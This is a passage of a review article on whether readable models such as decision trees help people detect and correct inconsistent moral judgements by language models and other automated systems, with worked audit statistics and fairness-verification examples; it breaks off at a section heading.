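# Do transparent models help people find and correct inconsistent moral judgements by machines?

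## What counts as an inconsistent moral judgement, and what is a transparent model?

Automated systems increasingly give moral judgements or make decisions that carry moral weight, such as when they advise people on quarrels with a partner, screen what others may post, or grade the output of other systems. Many of them are large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and reply to what users type. Such systems sometimes treat like cases differently. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten language models whether it is ok to abuse a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and then asked the same about a man. Each model answered each version fifty times, in a fresh conversation each time, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for the woman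 and 6.10 for the man.

A common proposal is to make moral judgements with models whose workings people can read, so that people can find and correct contradictions of this kind. Much of the evidence on whether this helps comes from tasks with no moral content, where a measurement or a later event settles the right answer. These results may not apply to cases where people dispute the right answer.

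### Kinds of inconsistency

A system's moral judgements are inconsistent if they differ between cases that have no morally relevant difference, or if one of them contradicts a principle the system also applies. Disagreement between two models or two people does not count as inconsistency in this sense.

The simplest kind of inconsistency is giving different answers to the same question. When Bolzoni and Capraro repeated their questions, Mistral Small 4's answers ranged over nearly the whole scale in three of the four versions. Claude Fable 5's answers had similar averages, close to the midpoint, but hardly varied. Bolzoni and Capraro call the first pattern instability and the second consistent uncertainty, and averages alone would not distinguish them.

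Rewording can have the same effect as repetition. A model that answers yes to "do you approve?" ought to answer no to "do you oppose?", and Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that models often answer yes to both or no to both. He separates the judgement from the pull of the word with two quantities. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses a course of action when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and $p_-$ the probability that it endorses the same course when "no" is the endorsing answer. Then

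$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-,$$

where $z$ estimates the stance and $b$ the pull of the word "yes". A model that supports the course under both wordings has $p_+ = p_- = 1$, so $z = 1$ and $b = 0$. A model that answers yes to everything has $p_+ = 1$ and $p_- = 0$, which gives $z = 0$ and $b = 1$: it has a favourite word and no readable stance. Anyone who puts only one of the two questions sees the same "yes" from both models. The order in which the options appear on the page can pull in the same way, and Huang varies that too.

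The apocalypse questions form a matched pair, meaning two cases that differ only in a feature that should not change the judgement. To build such pairs, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, had language models write stories of misconduct with placeholders for the wrongdoer and the victim, had other models check the stories for hints of gender, and only then filled in the gender. In one story, the narrator has diverted money meant to buy winter sugar for a jointly run apiary. One version begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend, and the other begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend. This pair differs in two features, because the wronged partner's gender changes along with the narrator's, so a harsher reply to the man could be a response to either. The stories about public conflicts avoid this problem by leaving the other party's gender unstated.

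Si and colleagues also show that two replies can reach the same verdict but treat people unequally. They used another language model to count the punitive and sympathetic wording in each reply and to record whether the reply put all the blame on the narrator. For example, a system may condemn diverting the sugar money in both versions, but explain the woman's behaviour and lecture the man.

What counts as the output also depends on who or what will use it. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each of a few fixed answers so that other software can act on the top one. For children's phrases with no clue to the writer's gender, a model called clef-flash put an average probability of 0.59 on "girl" rather than "boy". Among its top answers that named one or the other, 89% were "girl". Guessing a child's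 gender is not a moral judgement, but in moral judgements too, a slight lean in the probabilities becomes a heavy one when a program acts only on the top answer. Havinga recommends that audits read a model's output the same way its application does.

Preferences can also run in a circle. Suppose a system for allocating a hospital bed ranks patient A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each answer may look reasonable, and no two contradict each other. But together they give the system no usable ranking, because whichever patient gets the bed, it has ranked another one higher. A test built from matched pairs would miss this, since the fault only appears across all three comparisons.

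Finally, a verdict can contradict a principle that the system has stated. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for such contradictions within a single ethical outlook, such as deontology, the view that rules make an act right or wrong whatever its results. They gave a model three variants of one scenario, translated each reply into logical statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and compared the replies in pairs. For example, a reply that forbids all lying clashes with one that permits a lie to spare someone harm. A mixture of AI agents and human annotators translated the replies, so a clash may come from an error in translation.

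In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu use "coherence" to mean agreement between a system's beliefs and its choices. The four language models they tested in April 2025 rated choices such as worker safety versus pollution control as difficult, but chose with more certainty than people do. This is a weaker case of inconsistency than a broken principle, because a person can find a decision hard and still make it firmly.

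### Consistent and wrong, different and right

Consistency matters in moral judgement because, as Nokhiz and colleagues point out, the main schools of moral philosophy each presuppose some form of it. Deontology requires that a judgement on one case extend to every relevantly similar case. Consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, requires a stable ranking of those outcomes. Virtue ethics requires a character that does not change with the phrasing of the question.

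A consistent system is not necessarily a good one. In every version of the apocalypse experiment, regardless of the act or victim, Llama 4 Scout answered 1.00 and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7.00. Both are consistent on these questions, but they cannot both be right. Consistency also doesn't determine how to correct GPT-5.5, since either lowering its answer about the man to 1.04 or raising its answer about the woman to 6.10 would remove the inconsistency.

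Havinga also notes that humans show a similar asymmetry, which psychologists call moral chivalry, and that a model can match human judgement and still be biased. He assumes that the acceptability of harming a person should not depend on that person's gender, and calls this a normative position which "the data cannot settle". Every count of inconsistent pairs depends on a premise like this, because somebody has to decide beforehand which features are irrelevant.

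That decision is fairly easy for gender and much harder elsewhere. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) compared models' verdicts on original and edited versions of dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, which gives her severe anxiety. His post ended by asking whether he was in the wrong. When the researchers replaced that ending with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him.

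That could be called an inconsistency, because he treats his girlfriend the same way in both versions. But in the new ending he no longer doubts himself, and someone judging his attitude as well as his act could reasonably take that into account. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore distinguish edits that preserve the dilemma, such as a change in the weather, from edits that add to it, and they accept that a changed verdict after an addition may be a sound response to new evidence. Different verdicts are a reason to look for a relevant difference between the cases, and they are inconsistent only if there is none.

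### Models a person can read

A transparent model class is a family of models whose decision procedures a person can read directly. A black box is the opposite, a model whose inner workings the user cannot see or follow. The usual candidates for transparency are easiest to picture with an invented system that decides whether someone deserves blame for spending shared money.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions in which every path ends in a verdict. The first question might be whether the partner agreed to the spending, and the next might be whether the partner lost anything by it.

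A rule list is a series of if-then statements in a fixed order, and the first one that fits the case decides it. For example, a rule list might assign no blame if the partner agreed, otherwise partial blame if the money went on an emergency, and otherwise full blame.

A weighted sum multiplies each fact about a case by a weight and adds the results: $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$, where each $x$ records a fact and each $w$ is its weight. If the weights are 3 for acting without consent, 2 for causing a loss and −1 for apologising, a person who does all three scores 4. The verdict is blame if the score reaches a set threshold.

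Attention is a component of many neural networks, including large language models. At each step, it gives every part of the input a number, called an attention weight, that sets how much that part contributes to the next step. A person can print these weights next to the words of a case, but the output also depends on other calculations.

Whether any of these is transparent depends on the definition. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) provides the most widely used distinctions. It discusses machine learning in general, with examples from medicine and credit scoring. Simulatability applies to the whole model and requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the answer in reasonable time. For practical purposes, it is how well a person can predict the model's answer. Decomposability applies to the model's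 parts and requires each input, weight and rule to have a meaning a person can state. Algorithmic transparency applies to the learning procedure, and an example is a proof that training will settle on a single solution.

Lipton denies that trees, rules or weighted sums are transparent by nature, because they can be too large for a reader to understand. A deep tree can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. He observes that a tree can grow much faster than the path through it. If every path has ten yes/no questions, tracing one case takes ten steps, but the tree has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ endings, and someone has to read them all to know everything it might do.

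Decomposability is also fragile because a person may be able to read a weight and still misunderstand what it means. In Lipton's example, a weighted sum predicts flu risk, and the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight on "apologised" in a moral model could change sign in the same way if people tend to apologise after graver wrongs.

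Post hoc explanation works differently. It is an account of a model's output that someone or something produces separately from the computation that gave the output. One system may choose an action while a second, trained on explanations from people, supplies the reasons. Lipton warns that such reasons can be plausible and misleading at once, and he compares them with college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often covered for discrimination. For someone hunting for contradictions this is a serious weakness, because a fluent explanation of each of two verdicts can make both look fine. (Hubbard and colleagues use "transparency" for openness about guiding values and moral reasoning, which is closer to what a system tells its users than to anything in Lipton's list.)

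### Finding a fault, explaining it and repairing it

Helping people with errors covers three tasks. Detection is noticing that an output is wrong. Diagnosis is finding what in the model produced it. Correction is changing the output or the model.

Bolzoni and Capraro detected GPT-5.5's double standard by comparing its answers to two questions, without seeing inside the model. They write that they cannot explain why particular models diverge, because the training data and later adjustments are proprietary. The best argument for transparency is that a readable model might have let them find the reason. But such a model would not have helped them detect the double standard, and it could not have shown them which of the two answers to keep.

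The jobs also fall to different people. A reviewer usually sees one output at a time and decides whether to accept it. An auditor examines the whole model and can invent cases to test it. A reviewer who receives only the question about the man cannot detect the inconsistency, however alert they are, because there is no second answer to compare with the first. In the tree with ten questions per path, the reviewer needs to read only the ten questions behind an output, while the auditor needs to read the whole tree.

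Reviewers risk overreliance, which means following a model's output when the available information gives good reason not to. Both overreliance and accuracy are harder to establish in a moral dispute than where the right answer is known. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva observe that correctness is undefined in normative judgement, so researchers commonly score moral models by agreement with people. When those people disagree, there is a noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model can reach. If seven people in ten give one answer to every question and three give the other, no model can match more than 70% of their answers.

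### Interpretability as a debugging tool

Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) make a fairly explicit case for readable moral machines in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*. They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a program that makes moral decisions with some autonomy. They hold that interpretability (their word for transparency and post hoc explanation together) is a "debugging tool" that the people involved in a moral decision can use to correct errors and prevent new ones. They arrange the options in a loose order: black box, black box with post hoc explanations, algorithmic transparency, and decomposability. In their view, each agent has a minimum level of interpretability that depends on how it is built.

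Three features of an agent's construction matter. The first is the source of its morality, which may be principles set by its designers (top-down), examples from its environment (bottom-up), or a mixture. Vijayaraghavan and Badea advise against purely bottom-up agents because they are more likely to learn improper principles. The second is scale, because an agent with more power to affect the world exposes people to more risk. The third is purpose. For a single-task agent, they ask for guarantees about its behaviour, in the form of logical rules or probabilistic limits. They say a general-purpose agent should also explain its steps as it works, or be decomposable for the task at hand. They accept that a black box can be trusted enough in a narrow, well-defined task.

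They also separate developers from end users because, in their view, the two need different explanations. This is the closest they come to distinguishing people who audit a model from people who review its outputs, but the groups don't match, because an outside auditor may have no power to change the model and a developer may never see a live case.

Two steps in the argument look doubtful. First, the levels are ordered by how hard each kind of agent is to build, but an agent that is harder to build is not necessarily more useful for finding faults. Second, Vijayaraghavan and Badea set simulatability aside because they believe complete decomposability includes it. Lipton's large trees count against this, since every question in such a tree can be in plain words while the whole tree is too big to hold in mind. An auditor looking for two branches that contradict each other needs the whole tree.

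Vijayaraghavan and Badea call their recommendations "general safety rules based on limited evidence" and expect the minimum levels to change as more evidence arrives. Their paper is an overview and a proposal, and it contains no experiment in which people used any of the levels to find or correct a moral error.

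## How often do automated moral judgements contradict one another, and can this be found without seeing inside?

Researchers can look for contradictions between a system's moral judgements by asking it questions and comparing its replies, as Bolzoni and Capraro did with the apocalypse questions. They do not need to see the model's workings or know the right answer.

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, and only 28 checked whether verdicts agreed across similar cases or repeated questions. Snoswell and colleagues want more consistency tests, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions and a single reference answer may not exist.

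### Testing a black box, step by step

Suppose a company uses a language model to decide whether employees deserve blame for breaking rules, and an auditor suspects that nationality affects the verdicts. She writes three stories, each in two versions that differ only in the employee's nationality. She gives each version to the model 20 times, in a new conversation each time so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The results below are invented.

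| Story | Blame in version A | Blame in version B | Difference in share | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed laptop | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Shared password | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Padded expenses | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.65 | 4.2 |

If she had asked about each version of the password story only once, the answers could easily have misled her. The model blames the employee about half the time whatever the nationality, so two single answers would differ about half the time.

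The third step is therefore to work out how large a difference chance alone would produce. If $n$ is the number of answers per version and $p$ is the share of "blame" across both versions, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the padded expenses, $p = 25/40 = 0.625$ and $n = 20$, which gives a standard error of about 0.15. The observed difference of 0.65 is more than four standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 pairs. For the other two stories the difference is smaller than one standard error, so she has no evidence that nationality matters in them.

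Finally, she counts the violations and finds them in a third of the pairs. The cut-off needs some care because chance alone produces differences larger than two standard errors about one time in 20. An auditor who tests 100 pairs at that cut-off should therefore expect about five false alarms.

The password story is still a problem, because a model that blames an employee in one conversation and excuses the same employee in the next contradicts itself. But nationality doesn't cause this contradiction, so she should count it separately. Her test could also miss a small effect. When answers split evenly, she needs 800 answers per version for a difference of 0.05 to reach two standard errors.

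Answers do vary this much by chance. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 requests to GPT-4o for advice on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. OpenAI's o1-mini answered yes 99.2% of the time when asked the same thing 1,000 times.

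### Edited stories

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran this kind of test on 2,939 dilemmas from the forum. They asked four models to choose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is no verdict.

To measure chance variation, they picked 200 dilemmas and collected 15 answers to each from every model. They summarised the spread with normalised entropy,

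$$H = \frac{-(p_1 \log p_1 + p_2 \log p_2 + \dots + p_5 \log p_5)}{\log 5},$$

in which $p_1$ to $p_5$ are the shares of a model's answers that went to each of the five verdicts. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they spread evenly over all five verdicts. Twelve answers for one verdict and three for another give 0.31. The averages ran from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3.

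They then made eleven kinds of edit to the stories and counted a flip whenever the verdict differed from the model's most common verdict over three runs of the original. Surface edits removed a sentence or changed a trivial detail. Viewpoint edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. Persuasive edits added a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

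| Model | Three runs of the original disagree | Flips, surface edits | Flips, viewpoint edits | Flips, persuasive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the first column as a noise floor, the change expected from chance, and conclude that surface edits mostly stay within it. But this floor is too high for the comparison, because the first column counts a dilemma if any of three answers differs from the others, while a flip depends on one new answer. If a model gives a minority verdict 5% of the time, three answers will disagree about 14% of the time, but one new answer will differ from the majority of three only about 6% of the time. Some of the surface flips are therefore probably real.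 GPT-4.1's flip rate is nearly double even the published floor.

The viewpoint flips are well above the floor by any measure. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited stories and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that retelling a story can subtly change how responsible or distant a character seems, so some of these flips may reflect a relevant difference. Across all the edits, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all, and the rest changed only how blame was distributed.

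The paper also tests whether chance variation, measured as entropy, predicts flips. It calculates entropy from 14 of the 15 runs and counts flips against the remaining one, to avoid using the same answer twice. In the results section, the correlation ranges from $r = 0.23$ for GPT-4.1 to $r = 0.49$ for DeepSeek V3, but the abstract gives a higher range of 0.37 to 0.71. Squaring the figures from the results section suggests that entropy accounts for 5% to 24% of the variation in flips.

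An auditor can therefore repeat questions to find the dilemmas whose verdicts are most likely to flip, but getting the same answer each time is only weak evidence that a verdict is stable. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96% of the dilemmas, yet changing the viewpoint still flipped about one verdict in six.

The flips are most common in hard cases. When a model originally judged that no one was at fault, edits changed its verdict 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it judged that the other party was at fault. The overall rate of contradiction therefore depends heavily on how many hard cases the tester includes.

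Changing the instructions affected verdicts about as much as changing the viewpoint. On 100 unedited stories, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers put a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5%, although neither change adds a fact about the dilemma. In a similar test, models that reason at length before answering changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

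Newer models do better on some of these tests. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict for both wordings on at least nine of the ten. Madur also wrote ten scenarios in three versions that varied a characteristic such as nationality, race or religion, and counted a scenario as inconsistent if any version got a different verdict. Each model was inconsistent on one to three of these scenarios with extended reasoning off, and on one with it on.

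DeepSeek-V3.1 improved the most, from 0.30 to 0.10, but that is a difference of only two scenarios. Madur took three answers per version, and some models' verdicts varied between those three on as many as 7 of his 100 scenarios, so a single inconsistent scenario may be due to chance. His results are compatible with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's, because light rewording had small effects in both studies.

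### Yes, no and doing nothing

Models' self-contradictions would matter less if people contradicted themselves just as often. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies, the first of which gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction, than people did.

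Omission bias can be consistent. Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and a system could apply that principle evenly. The second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no" whichever way the question was phrased, which is much harder to defend. 404 Media gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help.

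People did not share the models' lean towards "no". Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that wording influenced people somewhat, but far less than it influenced the models. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, again found both biases in the models.

All four models are now old, and it was unclear why they leaned towards "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found that models leaned towards "no" regardless of what it meant. Replacing the neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" in English questions raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral answers.

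Huang set out to separate these influences in ten more recent models, with 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million questions. In an ordinary yes/no question, "no" is both a word and the last option on the page, so a model could favour it for either reason. Let $d_{yf}$ be the pull towards "yes" when "yes" comes first, and $d_{nf}$ the pull when "no" comes first. Both run from −1 to 1, and a negative value means a pull towards "no". Then

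$$b_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yf} - d_{nf}), \qquad b_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yf} + d_{nf}).$$

Swapping the order of the options reverses the sign of the position effect but not of the word effect, so adding and subtracting the results from the two orders isolates each effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, $d_{yf}$ was −0.91, close to the largest magnitude possible. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position at the end.

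GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost perfect on the same test, with a pull of −0.08 that could have been due to chance. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied which label stood for which answer. With these labels, Luna had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, the largest in the study. The ordinary test could not isolate this pull because answering "yes" there always means affirming the proposal, so a pull away from the word "yes" can cancel a pull towards affirming. An auditor who relied on the ordinary test would have ranked Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst.

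Huang also explains why the choice of dilemmas matters so much. He models the probability of endorsing a course of action under the two forms of a question as

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's underlying stance, $m$ is how far the form of the question shifts it, and $s$ is how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes. Take $m = 0.3$ and $s = 0.2$. If the model is evenly torn, with $\theta = 0$, the two forms produce endorsement 82% and 18% of the time. If it is firmly in favour, with $\theta = 1$, they produce 99.8% and 97%. The susceptibility is the same in both cases, but the second dilemma almost completely hides it. A tester who uses only easy questions can give a clean report to a model that is highly sensitive to wording.

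Some contradictions come from the answer format and disappear without it. When Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models record each decision, the two recording models agreed on 99.3% of the replies. The decisions also closely tracked the stances he had measured with rating scales.

### Contradicted principles

Testing whether a system contradicts its own principles is harder, because someone has to extract the principles from its replies first. Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of "up to 78%". They tested three small models (Mistral 7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B) on four scenarios under three schools of ethics, with three prompts for each combination, which gave 108 replies and 108 pairs to compare. The 78% is seven pairs out of nine, all from deontological replies to one scenario, in which a woman with dementia keeps asking for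 her dead husband. Over the whole study, the published tables add up to 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or 18%.

Even some of the 19 are doubtful. In the worked example for the dementia scenario, Llama was asked in one prompt whether it is morally correct to lie to the mother, and in a second whether it is correct to tell her the truth. It answered the first by saying that it depends on motives and consequences, and the second by saying that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her from harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two conditions are not logically equivalent, but a person could give both answers in one conversation without contradicting themselves.

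The library scenario gives a clearer case. Llama treated an even split of funds between branches as an obligation in one reply, but allowed in another that favouring the busy branches might be justified. With only one reply to each prompt, nobody can tell whether the prompt or chance caused the difference. The study shows that people can look for broken principles without seeing inside the models, but it gives little idea of how often language models break them.

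### Contradictions nobody looked for

All of these researchers detected inconsistencies by comparing answers, and several of the models they tested are proprietary. Detection therefore does not require a transparent model. The evidence bears directly on moral judgement, but only on language models' judgements about short written dilemmas.

Snoswell and colleagues found that nearly all the evaluations they surveyed used scenarios that already highlighted the morally relevant facts. By their assessment, just one made a model pick those facts out of raw information. A live system that screens thousands of untidy posts might therefore contradict itself more often than these tests suggest, or in different ways.

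The greater weakness is that a tester finds only the contradictions she thinks to test for. The auditor in the invented example tested nationality, so she would have learned nothing about age. She could test age too, but testing each separately could miss a model that treats people differently only when they are both old and foreign. Each extra feature multiplies the combinations she must test, and a model that takes free text has no finite list of cases to try. With a small enough readable model, an auditor could check every path instead.

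Doing well on one consistency test is also little evidence that a model will do well on another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a language model using its own scores for its moral arguments. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of highly ambiguous dilemmas, and afterwards on only 6.6%. But the rate at which it accepted the user's framing of a situation rose from 5.2% to 7.5%, and a separate, larger model that judged the same replies also found an increase. In 44.0% of conflicts, the trained model still sided with the narrator whichever side told the story, almost unchanged from 45.3% before training.

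Black-box tests also reveal little about causes. Huang showed that the word "no" affected Sonnet 4.5's answers more than the word's position did, so a tester can learn which part of the question matters. But he could not identify what inside the model responds to the word, and he leaves that to separate research on models with public weights.

Cheung and colleagues got somewhat closer to a cause in their fourth study, by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the version Meta had adapted for use as a chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did one that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training introduced the biases, at least in this family of models. Cheung's team could infer this without examining the models' weights, but only because they had several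 versions to compare. The comparison only identifies a stage of training, so a developer who wanted to repair the model would still not know which training examples, or which parts of the model, were responsible.

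## What can a person read off a decision tree, a rule list or a set of weights?

Different kinds of readable models take different amounts of work to check for contradictions, and checking them reveals different faults.

### Comparing the branches of a tree

Suppose a decision tree sets patients' priority for a donated kidney. It first separates patients under 50 from those who are 50 or over. In the younger group, heavy drinkers get low priority and everyone else gets high priority. In the older group, patients who have waited more than five years get high priority and the rest get low priority.

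The features in this tree are realistic. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) cites studies in which age, health status and responsibility systematically influenced how people allocated scarce medical resources.

The tree gives low priority to a 49-year-old heavy drinker who has waited six years, but high priority to a 51-year-old who drinks as much and has waited as long. A doctor who saw only one of these patients could easily explain the verdict by pointing to the younger patient's drinking or the older one's long wait. The fault appears only when someone compares the branches, because drinking counts only against patients under 50 and a long wait helps only those 50 or over.

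| Patient | Priority if under 50 | Priority if 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy drinker, waited over five years | Low | High |
| Heavy drinker, waited five years or less | Low | Low |
| Not a heavy drinker, waited over five years | High | High |
| Not a heavy drinker, waited five years or less | High | Low |

Age changes the verdict in the top and bottom rows, but in opposite directions. If the four kinds of patient are equally common at every age, half of the younger patients and half of the older ones get high priority. An auditor who compared only those rates would conclude that age makes no difference.

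One reason some people give for considering age, that a younger patient has more years to gain from a kidney, would not explain why the 51-year-old comes out ahead. Someone else might argue that heavy drinking threatens a kidney more if it has to last for decades. That could justify holding drinking against younger patients only, but not ignoring how long they have waited. Reading the tree shows which differences somebody has to justify, but it can't settle such arguments.

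Checking a tree against a stated principle takes less work. Suppose the hospital promises high priority to everyone who has waited more than five years. A reader can check the tree's four endings one at a time and find that the one for younger heavy drinkers breaks the promise.

### How the work grows

The endings of a tree are its leaves. Finding contradictions between them means comparing each of the $L$ leaves with the $L-1$ others. That counts every pair twice, so the number of comparisons is

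$$\frac{L(L-1)}{2}.$$

The kidney tree has 4 leaves and therefore 6 pairs of leaves to compare. A tree with six yes/no questions on every path has 64 leaves and 2,016 pairs, and comparing them would take about 34 hours at a minute each. With ten questions on every path there are 523,776 pairs, which would take more than four years of full-time work.

A program can make the comparisons instead. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which two leaves contain a violation if they give different verdicts, overlap on every feature that is allowed to matter, and differ on a feature that should not matter. Two leaves overlap on a feature if some value of that feature fits both.

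Suppose an auditor tells the program that age should not matter. Four of the six pairs of leaves in the kidney tree have different verdicts. The two leaves for patients under 50 don't overlap on drinking, and the two for older patients don't overlap on waiting time, so the program discards both pairs. The two remaining pairs match the top and bottom rows of the table.

The result depends on which features the auditor rules out. If she rules out drinking instead of age, the program finds one violating pair, the two leaves for patients under 50, and does not flag the patients aged 49 and 51. If she rules out both features, one search covers patients who differ in age, drinking or both, and finds three pairs.

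Calzavara and colleagues stress that tests on sample cases can reveal discrimination but can never prove its absence. A search that covers every leaf can prove it. Their method also lists conditions under which the forbidden features cannot change the verdict, starting with the shortest. For the kidney tree with age forbidden, there would be two such conditions: the patient drinks heavily and has waited five years or less, or the patient does not drink heavily and has waited more than five years.

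### Searching models that nobody could read

The same idea works on models far too large for a person to search by hand. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, searched models made of 50 trees whose outputs add up to one verdict. Each tree had up to three questions on a path, and so up to eight leaves. A case ends at one leaf in every tree, which allows up to $8^{50}$ combinations of leaves, a number with 46 digits. Many of these combinations are impossible because they require contradictory answers, such as an age both under 30 and over 60.

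Zhao and colleagues therefore wrote the conditions for a violation as a logical formula and had a solver search for pairs that satisfied it, instead of listing the combinations. They trained their models on five datasets covering income, bank customers, reoffending, credit and law students. The search finished in all 25 set-ups, taking 131 seconds on average and 557 at most. They warn that the time rises steeply with model size.

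They also ran four black-box testing programs on the same models for an hour each. In one model of law students, changing a protected feature could alter the verdict for about 0.09% of possible inputs. Two of the four programs found no such inputs. The search that used the model's structure mapped all of them in under four minutes.

This is good evidence that access to a model's inner structure helps with detection. It is weaker evidence that models people can read help, because nobody could follow 50 trees at once and a program did all the searching. Zhao and colleagues also mention similar methods for neural networks. An auditor with access to the model and a powerful enough search program doesn't need to understand the model.

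The 0.09% is a share of all possible inputs, not of real people. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, a 2021 paper on training and checking trees for fairness, likewise considers people who could exist as well as those in a dataset. Calzavara and colleagues see this as an advantage for minorities, who may hardly appear in test data. But some of the violating pairs may describe combinations of features that no person has, so an auditor has to judge which pairs matter.

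None of these searches requires knowing the right answer, so they should work just as well on moral verdicts, provided the model's input is a fixed list of named features. If someone describes a dilemma in their own words, a person or another model must first turn the description into features, for example by deciding whether the person in it counts as a heavy drinker. If a language model does this and applies a stricter standard to women, searching the tree won't reveal the bias.

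### Two triage guidelines as trees

People have also found differences between real decision procedures by turning them into trees. In *Modeling for Explainability* (in a 2021 symposium volume edited by Schäfer and Quint), Cociancig, Lüth and Drechsler compared the German and Austrian guidelines for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. They translated each guideline by hand into a decision tree, which served as a surrogate model (a simpler model that stands in for the original).

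The trees differ in where they place the patient's prospect of success. German doctors had to assess it before admission. Under the Austrian guideline, it mattered only as a reason to stop treatment that had already begun. A patient with poor prospects could therefore get a bed in Austria, at least for a while, and be refused one in Germany.

Cociancig and colleagues also calculated the question's information gain, which measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It was 0.76 for Germany and 0.75 for Austria. They treat the small gap as a sign that the question's position matters, but a reader who saw only those two numbers would probably conclude the guidelines were the same.

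They then ran 100 synthetic patients through both procedures. The Austrian one initially admitted 56% and the German one 39%. Most of that gap presumably comes from the way they scored patients' health, which used different criteria for each country, partly random data and cut-offs they chose themselves. The position of the question can explain only a small part of the gap, because they assumed 96% of patients had good prospects in both countries, so asking earlier would exclude only about four patients in a hundred.

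The difference in order is a more reliable finding than the admission rates, but it too depends on an interpretation, because Cociancig and colleagues equated the German "prospect of success" with the Austrian criteria of hopelessness and proportionality. They say they are not qualified to judge whether either procedure is fair, and that synthetic data could not show whether it is.

The two guidelines conflict with each other, but each is internally consistent. The researchers found the conflict by laying out both procedures in the same form and comparing them question by question. An auditor could compare two branches of one tree in much the same way. The researchers did not test whether other readers would notice the difference, or whether it would have been just as clear from the written guidelines.

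### Reading a weighted sum

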